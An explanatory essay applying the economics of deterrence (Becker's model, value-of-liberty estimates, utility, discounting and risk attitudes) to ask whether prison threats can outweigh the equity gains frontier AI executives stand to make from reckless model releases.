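# Whether the threat of prison can offset the equity stakes of frontier AI leaders

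## What do frontier AI leaders stand to gain, and how is a threat of prison meant to work?

Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX), build the most capable general-purpose AI models. A frontier AI leader is a founder or senior executive who can decide how fast and how carefully such a company builds and releases its models. Many of these leaders also own part of the company, so a decision to move faster can make them much richer. If the decision ends in disaster and a court finds it criminal, the worst punishment they can realistically expect is life in prison. Some lawmakers have proposed bills that would imprison AI executives, which raises the question of whether that threat is big enough to change the decisions of someone with billions at stake.

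### The stakes

In October 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the registration statement a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. According to the filing's ownership table, which Lichtenberg (2026) reviewed in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, each of the seven co-founders held between 232 million and 244 million shares, or about 1.4% of the company. The percentage is an estimate because Anthropic gave no total share count, but it disclosed that one block of 846.8 million shares made up 5% of the total, which implies about 16.9 billion shares.

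A leader's stake, meaning the shares and options in the company that the leader owns, has a definite value only at a stated price and date. Investors in Anthropic's last private funding round, in May and June 2026, paid the equivalent of $58.90 a share, which values each co-founder's 240 million shares at roughly $14 billion. Anthropic then listed on the stock market on November 19 at $83 a share, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), which makes each holding worth about $20 billion. Trading opened that day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17. By the next afternoon the price had fallen to $85, according to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so each co-founder had lost nearly $3 billion on paper since the previous day's close.

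Leaders at other companies are in very different positions. *Chi è Greg Brockman, il cofondatore di OpenAI* (Park, 2026) puts the fortune of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, at $25.5 billion. Nearly all of it comes from his stake of just under 3% in OpenAI, though he also holds about $471 million of shares in the payments firm Stripe, according to 虎嗅网's *OpenAI总裁Greg Brockman身家255亿美元首次进入福布斯美国富豪榜前50* (2026), a Chinese account of the Forbes rich list. The same account says that the chief executive, Sam Altman, owns no direct equity in OpenAI. Altman, who has said he does the job because he loves it, has a fortune of about $3.3 billion. OpenAI was also in early talks with investors that could raise its valuation from $852 billion to $1.2 trillion. Ignoring dilution from new shares, that would add about $10 billion to the value of Brockman's stake and nothing to Altman's direct holding.

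Musk is at the other extreme, with a 48.4% stake in SpaceX that was worth nearly $907 billion in August 2026, according to Chowdhury (2026), *Elon Musk’s SpaceX stake valued at nearly $907 billion after IPO*. About a quarter of his 6.42 billion shares are conditional, with about 1.3 billion restricted and another 350 million in options he has yet to exercise, according to InternetUA's *Ілон Маск володіє 48,4% SpaceX* (2026). The rest are in trusts that he controls. SpaceX also launches rockets and runs a satellite internet business, so only part of this fortune depends on AI, but that part could still be larger than the whole stake of any Anthropic co-founder.

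The Anthropic co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their personal shares to philanthropic causes. Anthropic describes these pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable, with the timing and recipients still open (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). At the listing price, each founder would keep about $4 billion after fulfilling the pledge, or about $20 billion after revoking it. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already put 4.6 million shares into donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose donors give up ownership but still advise on where the money goes. Those shares were worth about $380 million at the listing price, or around 2% of his previous holding.

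It is hard to say how much the pledge reduces the temptation. A founder who cares only about money they can spend on themselves would gain four-fifths less if they kept the pledge. But someone who pledges billions presumably cares what the money does, and would still want a higher share price because it would pay for more of the work they want to fund.

Anthropic's founders can also give away nearly all their shares without giving up control. The seven together hold 50.1% of the shareholder votes through a special share, and each keeps a say in how to cast those votes as long as they retain 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. A separate trust can appoint a majority of Anthropic's board, but the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust (Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). Leaders can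 therefore have power over a frontier company without a large direct stake in it. Altman runs OpenAI with no direct stake, though Musk has both the largest fortune and more than 82% of SpaceX's votes.

### Becker's model of deterrence

The usual account of how a threat of punishment works goes back to the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. Becker assumed that people decide whether to break the law much as they make any other decision. He later traced the idea to a day when he was late for a student's oral examination at Columbia University and had to choose between a paid parking lot and an illegal space on the street. He considered the chance of a ticket, the size of the fine and the price of the lot, and parked on the street. If, for example, the lot cost $20 and a ticket cost $100, the street would be cheaper on average as long as the chance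 of a ticket was below one in five.

Now take a leader who is deciding whether to skip a safety test in order to release a model sooner. Let *G* be what the leader gains by skipping the test compared with running it, and let *p* be the chance that the leader goes to prison for it. Let *D* be the disutility of prison, which is how bad the term would be for the person who serves it, in units that one can compare with *G*. The threat deters the leader when

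*p* × *D* > *G*

The left-hand side is the expected sanction: the chance of punishment multiplied by how bad the punishment is for that person. Economists and criminologists call *p* the certainty of punishment. Severity is how long or harsh the punishment is, and *D* grows with it. In this simple version a lawmaker can trade one for the other. Suppose that a long term is as bad for the leader as losing $1 billion, and a shorter one as bad as losing $200 million. A 10% chance of the long term and a 50% chance of the short one then give the same expected sanction, $100 million. Either would deter a leader who stands to gain $90 million, and neither would deter one who stands to gain $110 million. (These figures are illustrations, not estimates.)

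Becker's own formula is a little more general. Write *Y* for the offender's income from the offence, *f* for the punishment expressed in money, and *U* for utility, the satisfaction that a given income brings. The offender's expected utility is

*EU* = *p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*)

and the person offends if this is higher than the utility of obeying the law. For somebody risk-neutral, who is indifferent between a sure amount and a gamble with the same average, utility rises in a straight line with income, and the formula reduces to the average income *Y* − *p* × *f*. The law deters this person when that average is lower than the income from obeying. Since *G* is the difference between *Y* and the law-abiding income, that happens exactly when *p* × *f* is greater than *G*. This is the simple inequality again, with *f* in place of *D*.

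*G* is the amount the shortcut adds to a leader's stake, not the whole stake. An Anthropic co-founder who already has $20 billion of shares will still have them after running the safety test. Suppose a faster release would raise a company's value by 10%. At the prices above, that is worth about $2 billion to an Anthropic co-founder, $2.5 billion to Brockman and $91 billion to Musk. Altman would gain nothing through direct shares. If the release has only a 50% chance of producing that rise and otherwise leaves the share price unchanged, the expected gains are half as large. These are still enormous sums for a single decision, and the company makes many such decisions.

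There is some reason to think that investors reward speed. In Mowshowitz's summary of the S-1, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI help build its own successors, and the company warns that it will lose to rivals if it fails to do so. Mowshowitz also concluded that Anthropic would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement. A leader who believes the company's warning expects to gain from moving fast and to lose from waiting while rivals do not. Both belong in *G*, because *G* compares the reckless choice with the careful one.

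The relevant *p* is the leader's own estimate. A law that would lead to a conviction half the time does little to deter leaders who put the chance at one in a hundred. The inequality also assumes that a leader who goes to prison keeps the gain. That is a strong assumption, and the calculation changes if a court can take the shares away.

### Why prison, when there are fines

Becker preferred fines to prison wherever fines would work, because a fine moves money from the offender to somebody else and society as a whole loses little. When an offender goes to prison, he loses years of freedom and earnings, and the public pays for guards and buildings. If a big enough fine could always deter executives, there would be little economic case for imprisoning them.

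Fines are limited by what a company can pay. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand at the time of its filing, by Mowshowitz's count, and the share sale then brought in $93.5 billion, some of it for shareholders who were selling. Even if all of it had gone to the company, the total would be about $225 billion. If an accident with a frontier model killed 100,000 people and a court awarded $10 million for each death (both numbers are illustrative), the bill would be $1 trillion, more than four times what the company could pay in cash. Anthropic's market value is more than $1 trillion, but that price reflects hopes of future profit, and much of it would disappear on the day of the accident. Other creditors would also have claims on the company's money, since Anthropic has roughly $800 billion of computing commitments.

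Once a disaster is large enough to bankrupt the company, an even worse one costs it nothing extra. An accident ten times as deadly would produce a bill of $10 trillion, but the company would still lose only what it has. This weakens the incentive to prevent the largest harms, which are the ones that most worry people about frontier AI.

The people the company harmed cannot simply collect the rest of what it owes them from its owners. Limited liability means that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. If Anthropic went bankrupt, its co-founders would lose their shares but would not have to sell their houses to cover the shortfall. The rule protects them only as owners, so a court can still fine leaders or order them to pay damages for something they personally did wrong.

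But a personal fine has the same defect on a smaller scale, because nobody can pay more than they own. Most of a founder's fortune is shares in the company that caused the disaster, so the greater the harm, the less a court can collect. Each Anthropic co-founder was worth about $20 billion on paper on the day of the listing, and sold about 3.38 million shares for about $280 million. If the remaining shares had become worthless the next day, a court could have collected at most that $280 million, less tax, plus whatever else the founder owned.

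Prison can still punish a founder whose company has collapsed, because bankruptcy does not reduce the years they have left to lose. Prison is also harder to pass on to someone else. A company can often pay an executive's legal bills and damages, directly or through insurance, but it cannot serve a prison sentence for them. This is the basic economic case for including prison among the penalties for reckless AI development, and it does not depend on whether executives deserve it.

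Prison also has a limit, though, because it cannot take more than the rest of a person's life. Somebody aged 45 can expect to live roughly another 35 years, so for them a 500-year sentence is no worse than a 50-year one. Once the term covers the rest of the leader's life, lengthening it does not increase *D*. Even if conviction were certain, the expected sanction could not exceed the disutility of losing every remaining year of freedom, and at any lower chance of conviction it is only a fraction of that.

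A prison sentence can take at most the rest of a person's life, while the value of an equity stake has no fixed limit. Between the private round in the spring and the listing in November, the rise in Anthropic's share price added almost $6 billion to each co-founder's stake, and a later rise could in principle add ten times as much. Life in prison would take about as many years from Altman, who has no direct stake, as from Brockman or Musk. The question is whether the threat of prison can outweigh a gain that can keep growing, and how likely prison would have to be to do so.

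## How much money would outweigh a prison term?

Comparing a prison term with a rise in the value of someone's shares requires measuring both in the same units, and economists mostly use money. They look for people who pay to stay free, or who risk their freedom for money, and infer from those choices how much a year of freedom is worth to them.

### What people pay to stay free

Bail decisions can help estimate how much money people would give up to stay out of jail. In the United States, a defendant can often leave jail before trial by posting bail, a deposit that the court keeps if the defendant fails to return. When bail goes up, some defendants who would have paid a lower amount stay in jail instead, and the amount at which they make that choice is roughly what freedom is worth to them. But defendants with high and low bail are hard to compare, because judges set higher bail for some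 defendants than for others and the two groups differ in other ways too.

The Philadelphia bail experiment, the subject of Goldkamp's *Judicial Guidelines for Bail*, avoided this problem. Researchers chose eight judges at random to follow new bail guidelines and eight others as a comparison group, and recorded their decisions for 14 months. Abrams and Rohlfs (2011) used data from this experiment in *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom* to estimate that the typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom. That is about $11 a day, or $4,000 a year.

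This is a very low price, and Abrams and Rohlfs gave two reasons for it: the defendants were unusually poor, and many may have been unable to borrow. Nationally, the median bail is almost a year's income for the typical person who cannot post it, according to Prison Policy Initiative's *Detaining The Poor*. Somebody with no savings and no lender will stay in jail however much they hate it. Defendants also seem to lose far more from detention than they can pay to avoid it. Yang (2017), in *Toward an Optimal Bail System*, estimates that a detained defendant loses more than $18,000 in earnings over a working life, before counting the mental cost of confinement or the risk of injury or death in jail. Yang studied different defendants from those in the Philadelphia experiment, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the $4,000 mostly reflects how little money people had.

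In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) compared jail with crime rather than with money, asking people how much time in jail would be as bad as being the victim of various crimes. The median respondent equated a day in jail with a burglary, three days with a robbery and a month with an aggravated assault. The answers were very similar across social classes, so rich and poor may dislike jail about equally and differ mainly in how much a dollar matters to them.

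Bank robbers put a much higher price on their freedom than the Philadelphia defendants did. Mastrobuoni and Rivers (2018), in *Optimizing Criminal Behaviour and the Disutility of Prison*, had records of 4,969 robberies in Italy between 2005 and 2007, including how long each one lasted and how much the robbers took. Every extra minute in the bank brings in more cash but also gives the police another minute to arrive. Let *y* be the cash a robber collects per minute, *λ* the chance of arrest in the next minute, and *t* the number of minutes already spent inside. The robber should leave when one more minute is no longer worth the risk, which happens when

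*y* = *λ* × (*y* × *t* + *D*)

The left-hand side is the cash from another minute. The right-hand side is the chance of arrest multiplied by what the robber loses if arrested, which is the cash already taken plus *D*, the disutility of the prison term. Rearranging gives *D* = *y*/*λ* − *y* × *t*. With round numbers close to the averages in the data (€2,000 a minute, a 1% chance of arrest each minute, and a robber who leaves after four minutes), *D* is €200,000 − €8,000 = €192,000. The average sentence in a separate sample of convicted robbers was about 3.5 years, so *D* is about €55,000 for each year of freedom lost.

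Mastrobuoni and Rivers made this calculation for every robbery and got a median of between €67,000 and €130,000 per year of prison, depending on how heavily robbers discount the later years of a sentence and how much they learn about the likely haul once inside the bank. A busy robber could make about €75,000 a year, so these estimates are at least plausible. But they cover only people who had decided to rob a bank, and so leave out anyone who valued their freedom too highly to do it.

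Juries award far larger sums for wrongful imprisonment. *Pain Suffering and Jury Awards* (2021) estimates from such awards that the first year in prison does the prisoner about $1.5 million of harm and the tenth about $350,000. But juries are spending someone else's money after the imprisonment has happened, and part of the award is presumably for the injustice.

All of these prices are far below a frontier AI leader's stake. Twenty years in prison would be worth $80,000 at the bail price and €2.6 million at the top of the range for robbers. Even if a jury awarded the first-year rate for all 20 years, the total would be only $30 million. A 10% rise in Anthropic's value adds about $2 billion to each co-founder's shares. If the jury price applied to them, a co-founder would accept a guaranteed 20-year prison term in exchange for a rise of less than 0.2%.

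That price is absurdly low for somebody with $20 billion, who would hardly notice another $30 million but would surely notice 20 years in prison. The prices come from people for whom $1,000, or €100,000, was a lot of money, so they have to go up for richer people, by an amount that still has to be estimated.

### Do the rich have more to lose?

Suppose, for illustration, that a year in prison is as bad as losing $50,000 for a poor defendant and $1 million for a rich one. A 1% chance of serving that year is then as big a threat to the rich defendant as a 20% chance is to the poor one.

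Lott (1987), in *Should the Wealthy Be Able to "Buy Justice"?*, argued that if a year in jail is a heavier punishment for the rich, letting them buy better lawyers, and so a lower chance of conviction, can be consistent with efficient penalties. The conclusion was unpopular, and the article became an example of why other legal scholars kept their distance from economists. *Law and Economics the Road Not Taken* remarks that only an economics journal could have answered Lott's question with a yes.

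The same prison sentence costs a rich person more money, but that doesn't necessarily make the rich easier to deter, because they may also gain more from the offence. In *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment*, Polinsky and Shavell (1984) assume that wealthy people lose more from each year in prison, but that wealthy and poor people draw their gains from the same distribution. A shorter sentence is then enough to deter the wealthy, though the best sentence for them may still be longer because each extra year deters them more. Assuming the same gains for rich and poor is reasonable for an offence like illegal parking, where a billionaire saves about as much time as anyone else. It is a bad assumption for an offence that raises a company's share price, because the gain then grows with the number of shares a person owns.

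Polinsky and Shavell argue that prison is worse for the wealthy because they lose more income, but this argument is also weaker for founders. A surgeon or lawyer stops earning in prison, while a founder's shares go on rising or falling as before. A founder mostly loses the chance to enjoy the money, so how much a founder loses from a year in prison depends on how much better a free year is with $20 billion than with $10 billion, or with $10 million.

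A court also has to know who is rich before it can punish according to wealth. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment Revisited* (D'Antoni, Friehe and Tabbach, 2022) finds that the best total penalty increases with wealth if the authorities can observe wealth, but cannot do so if they can't, because rich offenders would pretend to be poor. The threat of prison can help get rich offenders to pay. In the model in *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment When Wealth is Unobservable* (Polinsky, 2006), offenders who do not pay the fine face a sentence long enough that the wealthy would rather pay a large fine than pretend to be poor and go to prison. The wealth of frontier AI leaders is easier to observe than that of most rich people, since stock market filings list many of their shares.

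### A worked example

The amount of money that would outweigh a prison term depends heavily on how much the value of a free year rises with wealth. The numbers below illustrate this and are not estimates of any real person's preferences.

A leader has 40 years left to live. A conviction would put them in prison for 20 of those years, and a year in prison is worth nothing to them. Let *W* be the leader's wealth, and let *u*(*W*) be the value of one free year to somebody with that wealth. A reckless choice raises *W* for certain, and the leader keeps the money even if convicted. If *p* is the chance of conviction, the careful choice is worth

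40 × *u*(before)

and the reckless choice is worth

(40 − 20*p*) × *u*(after)

because on average the leader loses 20*p* years. The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which the two are equal:

*p* = 2 × (1 − *u*(before)/*u*(after))

At any higher chance of prison, the leader prefers to be careful. If the formula gives more than 100%, even a guaranteed conviction would not deter them.

The simplest assumption is that *u* is proportional to wealth, so a free year with $20 billion is twice as good as one with $10 billion. Anyone who compares a prison term directly with the dollar value of a stake is making this assumption.

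Economists more often use a logarithm, here *u* = ln(*W* / $1 million). Each doubling of wealth then adds the same amount to the value of a year, so going from $10 billion to $20 billion adds as much as going from $10 million to $20 million. At $10 billion *u* is 9.21, and at $20 billion it is 9.90. The ratio is about 0.93, so *p* = 2 × 0.07, or 14%.

Or extra money might eventually stop making much difference to a person's life. With *u* = 1 − $1 million / *W*, the best possible year is worth 1, and somebody with $1 billion already gets 99.9% of that.

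| Wealth before and after | *u* proportional to *W* | *u* = ln(*W* / $1 million) | *u* = 1 − $1 million / *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion to $22 billion | 18% | 2% | 0.001% |
| $10 billion to $20 billion | 100% | 14% | 0.01% |
| $1 billion to $20 billion | impossible | 60% | 0.2% |
| $10 million to $1 billion | impossible | impossible | 20% |

The entries are break-even probabilities, and "impossible" means that even certain conviction would not be enough. For a rise from $10 billion to $20 billion, the break-even probability ranges from 100% to 0.01%, depending on the shape of *u*. No plausible disagreement about the size of a leader's stake could change it that much.

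Starting wealth matters nearly as much. The gain from $10 million to $1 billion is $990 million, about half the gain from $20 billion to $22 billion. Yet under the logarithm, a 2% chance of prison is enough to deter the person who already has $20 billion, while even certain prison would not deter the one with $10 million, because extra money matters less to someone who is already very rich. If *u* curves at all like this, the people hardest to deter with prison are those about to become rich, such as the founders of a small AI company that might suddenly be worth a lot.

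If prison were certain, money could outweigh the whole 20 years only by making each remaining free year twice as good, because the term takes half of the leader's remaining life. Under the logarithm, somebody with $10 million would need to end up with $100 million, somebody with $1 billion would need $1 trillion, and somebody with $10 billion would need $100 trillion, which is far more than any company is worth. If *u* levels off as in the last column, no sum would be enough for anyone who starts with $2 million or more.

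In this example, richer people are no harder to deter from seeking a 10% rise in wealth. If *u* is proportional to *W*, the break-even probability is 18% for everybody, because the gain and the loss from prison grow at the same rate. If *u* is logarithmic, the loss from prison grows faster than the gain, so the break-even probability falls as wealth rises. It is about 4% for someone with $100 million, 1.9% for an Anthropic co-founder with $20 billion, and 1.4% for Musk with his $907 billion stake in SpaceX. Musk would be slightly easier to deter than the co-founder, even though he would gain 45 times as many dollars.

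The robbery data are consistent with the disutility of prison rising at least in proportion to what a person could otherwise make. Robbers skilled enough to take twice as much per minute had a disutility of prison about 115% higher. But this compares more and less able bank robbers, so we can't use it to distinguish a logarithmic model from a linear one at $20 billion.

The logarithm in the example rests on a questionable assumption that a free year with $1 million is worth nothing, the same as a year in prison. Almost everyone with less than $1 million would still prefer freedom to prison. If the zero point is $10,000 instead, the break-even probability falls from 14% to about 10% for a rise from $10 billion to $20 billion, and from 60% to about 41% for a rise from $1 billion to $20 billion. The table therefore probably overstates how hard it would be to deter the logarithmic leader.

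The other assumption works in the opposite direction. "Before" in the table means the leader's wealth after a careful choice, which may differ from their wealth today. Suppose a founder with $20 billion in shares believes a slower release would let a rival take the market and cut the value of those shares to $1 billion. Their choice is then between $1 billion and $20 billion, and under the logarithm it takes a 60% chance of prison to deter them. A founder who is already rich can therefore act like someone who has yet to make a fortune, if they expect to lose most of their wealth by being careful.

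### What else money buys

The analysis so far assumes that people spend money on themselves. Extra money loses value fastest when used this way, because one person can only use so much. Surveys of well-being broadly support the logarithm across ordinary incomes, where each doubling goes with a roughly similar rise in reported satisfaction. But these surveys include very few billionaires, so they offer little evidence about how much satisfaction changes between $10 billion and $20 billion.

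The Anthropic co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares is a little more informative. If the value of a free year were proportional to private wealth, going from $20 billion to $4 billion would reduce the value of every remaining year by 80%. The reduction would be 16% under the logarithm and about 0.02% if *u* levels off. People don't usually volunteer for an 80% loss. The pledges are revocable, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the co-founders don't expect the last $16 billion to benefit them much personally.

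AI leaders may still get a lot out of extra money in other ways, such as by giving it away. If a charity can save a life for $5,000 (an illustrative price), the second $10 billion saves 2 million lives, the same as the first. The value of giving eventually falls as the best causes become fully funded, but much more slowly than the value of buying another house.

Philanthropy also breaks the formula's assumption that a year in prison is worth nothing, because a founder can give money away from a cell. Amodei's donor-advised funds, for example, could go on making grants if he were in prison. Someone who gives away their gains therefore keeps most of what they wanted from them even after a conviction, and it makes more sense to ask how many years of freedom they would trade for the donation. Suppose that a co-founder's shares rise by $10 billion, that $8 billion of this goes to charity, and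 that they value the donation as much as about five years of freedom. Ignoring the other $2 billion, the break-even probability is 5/20, or 25%. A leader with the same gain, no interest in charity and a *u* that levels off has a break-even probability of 0.01%. So generosity can make a leader harder to deter. If the co-founder would give up 20 years for the donation, the threat of a 20-year sentence won't deter them, however likely a conviction is.

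A conviction would immediately cost a founder much of the status that comes with being richer than other people. That status can stay attractive long after the money has lost its other uses, since a founder with $20 billion who compares themselves with Musk is still far behind. Polinsky and Shavell (1999) point out in *On the Disutility and Discounting of Imprisonment and the Theory of Deterrence* that the stigma may come mainly from having been in prison at all, and may not grow much with the length of the sentence. For a leader who cares mostly about reputation, two years in prison might be nearly as frightening as 20.

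Money can also buy political and legal influence. Another $10 billion may buy as much influence as the first, and some of that money can be used to reduce the threat of prison. *The Injustice of Inequality* (Shleifer, Glaeser and Scheinkman, 2003) models how wealthy people subvert courts through corruption, intimidation and other forms of influence. In the table, *p* stays the same however rich the leader becomes. But the leader with logarithmic utility who was indifferent between the careful and reckless choices would prefer the reckless one if they expected an extra $10 billion to lower their chance of conviction from 14% to 7%.

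## Does a taste for risk weaken the threat?

People often call founders risk-takers, but the term can mean several things, so it doesn't by itself show that the threat of prison works less well on them. A leader may like gambling with money, may mind an uncertain prison term less than a fixed term equal to its average length, or may underestimate the chance of being caught. Only the first two are attitudes to risk, and a law that deals with one of the three may do nothing about the others.

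Three questions would tell them apart. Would the leader rather have $20 billion for certain, or a coin flip between $10 billion and $30 billion? Would they rather serve 10 years for certain, or flip a coin between 8 years and 12? If their real chance of prison were 20%, what would they guess it to be? The answer to one question doesn't necessarily predict the others, since someone could happily gamble with billions and still hate a coin flip over years in prison.

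### Gambling with money

In the previous section's worked example, a reckless choice was certain to make the leader richer. In practice, a rushed release may fail, so the leader's attitude to financial risk matters a lot.

Suppose a leader will have $20 billion after a careful release, and an even chance of $10 billion or $30 billion after a rushed one, so that average wealth is the same either way. A risk-averse leader with the logarithmic *u* used earlier prefers the careful release even without any criminal law, because a free year is worth 9.90 after the careful release and 9.76 on average after the rushed one. A risk-neutral leader is indifferent, so any chance of prison is enough to deter them. A risk-seeking leader is harder to deter. If *u* is proportional to the square of wealth, a free year is worth 25% more on average after the rushed release, and a 20-year term deters the leader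 only if its probability is above 40%.

Becker used attitudes to risk to work out whether it is better to make punishment more likely or more severe. In his formula, an offender has income *Y* if free and *Y* − *f* if punished. Raising the chance of punishment *p* by 1% costs the offender, on average, 1% of

*p* × [*U*(*Y*) − *U*(*Y* − *f*)]

Raising the punishment *f* by 1% costs them about 1% of

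*p* × *f* × *U*′(*Y* − *f*)

where *U*′(*Y* − *f*) is the utility of one more dollar to somebody who has already paid *f*. Dividing both by *p* × *f* leaves a comparison between the average value of the dollars that the punishment takes and the value of the next dollar it would take. For a risk-seeker each dollar matters less as fewer remain, so the next dollar is worth less than the average one, and raising certainty deters more. For a risk-averse person raising severity deters more, and for a risk-neutral person the two are equal.

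If a risk-seeker's utility is the square of income, with income *Y* = 10, punishment *f* = 5 and chance of punishment *p* = 50%, the expected loss of utility is 37.5. Raising the chance of punishment by a fifth, to 60%, increases the loss to 45, while raising the punishment by a fifth, to 6, increases it only to 42.

### Gambling with years

Becker's *f* is a sum of money, and converting a prison term into money hides how the disutility of prison grows with the length of the term. Michael Block and Robert Lind analysed prison terms directly in 1975. According to Polinsky and Shavell, Block and Lind assumed that offenders are risk-seeking about years in prison and showed that, if so, raising the chance of prison deters more than lengthening the term.

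Polinsky and Shavell's 1999 article also covers the other cases. Let *d*(*s*), the total disutility of a term of *s* years, replace *D* in the earlier inequality. If every year is equally bad, *d*(*s*) rises in proportion to *s*. If prison gets harder to bear with time, as separation from family and friends becomes more painful, *d*(*s*) rises faster than *s*. If the first year is the worst, because the humiliation comes early and prisoners get used to prison life, *d*(*s*) rises more slowly than *s*.

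Their examples start with a 50% chance of 10 years and raise either the term or the chance by a fifth.

| Disutility of prison | 50% chance of 10 years | 50% chance of 12 years | 60% chance of 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for every year | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| The number of years squared | 50 | 72 | 60 |
| 200 for the first year, 10 for each later year | 145 | 155 | 174 |

The entries are expected sanctions in arbitrary units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. In the last row, the longer term increases the threat by 7% and the higher chance increases it by 20%.

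Polinsky and Shavell call someone whose *d*(*s*) rises more slowly than *s* a "risk preferrer" in imprisonment. Each extra year hurts such a person less than the one before. They mind years 11 and 12 less than years 9 and 10, so they prefer a coin flip between 8 and 12 years to 10 years for certain. The name is a little misleading, because they need not enjoy danger and may be very cautious with money.

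Polinsky and Shavell suggest that white-collar offenders are probably in this group, partly because even a short term carries most of the stigma. That seems right for a founder, who would probably lose control of the company after a conviction whether the term was 2 years or 20. But this is a guess, and a leader with young children might find the tenth year away from them worse than the first.

If the guess is right, a long maximum sentence is a much weaker threat than it appears. With a disutility of 200 for the first year and 10 for each later year, a 20-year term has a total disutility of 390, compared with 290 for 10 years and 200 for one year. Raising the maximum from 10 years to 20 therefore increases the threat by about a third, and a 20% chance of one year is a slightly bigger threat than a 10% chance of 20 years.

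This also makes it expensive to use longer prison terms in place of a higher chance of prison. Polinsky and Shavell consider a government that raises a 4-year term to 5 years and wants to catch fewer people without losing deterrence. If every year is equally bad, the chance of prison can fall from 30% to 24%. If the first year is the worst, the chance can fall only to 28.75%, and the average time served per offender rises from 1.2 years to 1.44. The government then saves very little on enforcement and spends more on prisons.

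### A 20-year sentence seen from today

Even if every year in prison is equally bad, a person deciding what to do now may care less about the later ones. Economists describe this with a discount rate. At 10%, a year in prison that starts a year from now counts 1/1.1, or about 91%, as much as one that starts today, and one that starts 10 years from now counts 39% as much. Polinsky and Shavell calculate that at this rate, doubling a 5-year term to 10 years increases its disutility by only 62%.

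Ordinary offenders seem to discount the future far more heavily than this. Polinsky and Riskind (2017), in *Deterrence and the Optimal Use of Prison, Parole, and Probation*, cite an estimate from Mastrobuoni and Rivers that each later year matters to bank robbers only 74% as much as the one before. They also cite a study in which people with discount rates of 58% or more were significantly more likely to commit crimes.

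The table below applies the same arithmetic to longer terms. The entries show how many years of immediate imprisonment each term is equivalent to.

| Discounting | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 3% a year | 4.7 | 8.8 | 15.3 | 23.8 |
| 10% a year | 4.2 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 10.8 |
| Bank robbers (each year counts 74% as much as the last) | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

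For the robbers, a 20-year sentence is hardly worse than a 10-year one, and anything longer makes no difference. At a 10% annual discount rate, going from 10 years to 20 increases the threat by 39%, about as much as raising the chance of prison from 10% to 14%. Going from 20 years to 40 adds another 15%.

AI leaders are presumably more patient than bank robbers. The Anthropic co-founders, for example, sold only about 1.4% of their shares at the listing. For a patient leader who discounts the future at 3% a year, doubling the maximum sentence from 10 to 20 years increases the threat by 74%.

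Discounting can also make a leader easier to deter. Polinsky and Shavell treat the gain from a crime as immediate, but a founder would enjoy an extra $10 billion over the rest of their life, and prison takes the nearest years of that life. In the earlier example, a leader with logarithmic *u* and 40 years to live could go from $10 billion to $20 billion at the risk of a 20-year term. The break-even probability was 14% without discounting. At a discount rate of 10%, it falls to 8% if the term starts at once, because the next 20 years make up 87% of the value of the leader's remaining life.

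But criminal cases take time. If the term starts 10 years after the decision, the break-even probability in this example rises to 21%. Lengthening the term from 20 years to 30, which would keep the leader in prison until death, lowers it only to 19%. So if leaders are impatient, prosecuting them quickly deters them more than lengthening the sentence.

### Does responding to certainty mean liking risk?

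Criminologists have long believed that the certainty of punishment deters crime more than its severity. In Becker's model, this implies that offenders are risk-seeking, unlike most people, who buy insurance and avoid large gambles. William Neilson and Harold Winter, and later Murat Mungan and Jonathan Klick, challenged this inference, arguing that someone can respond more to certainty than to severity without liking risk.

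Discounting can cause this, because it reduces the weight of the later years of a long sentence without changing the chance of prison. It can also happen because conviction often takes away the gain. Suppose, for illustration, that a risk-neutral leader would gain $100 million from an offence, that a court would confiscate the money on conviction, and that the prison term is as bad as losing a further $200 million. At a 30% chance of conviction, the offence is worth $70 million − $60 million = $10 million on average, so the leader goes ahead. Making the term a fifth worse lowers the average to −$2 million, but raising the chance of conviction by a fifth, to 36%, lowers it to −$8 million, because the leader is also more likely to lose the money. Losing a job or a reputation on conviction has the same effect.

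Evidence that executives respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity would give lawmakers a reason to spend money on detection and prosecution. It wouldn't show whether executives enjoy risk, because a cautious founder who expects to lose their shares, company and good name if convicted would react the same way.

### Misjudging the odds

Optimism is easy to confuse with a taste for risk. Someone who puts everything they own into a company with a one in ten chance of success looks like a gambler, but they may be quite cautious if they believe the chance is nine in ten.

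Good evidence suggests that people who run businesses are optimistic. Arnold Cooper, Carolyn Woo and William Dunkelberg surveyed 2,994 new business owners for a 1988 article. Of these, 81% put their own chance of success at 7 in 10 or better, and a third thought success was certain. Relatedly, executives at large companies are too sure of their forecasts. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 stock market forecasts from senior finance executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they were 80% sure would contain the market's return, but the actual return fell inside the range only 36% of the time.

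Neither study covered accidents or prison, and neither sample resembles the founders of a frontier AI company. The business owners had also just committed to their businesses, so they had reasons to sound confident. Still, forecasters whose ranges are too narrow tend to miss rare disasters, and criminal law would have to make AI leaders worry about those disasters.

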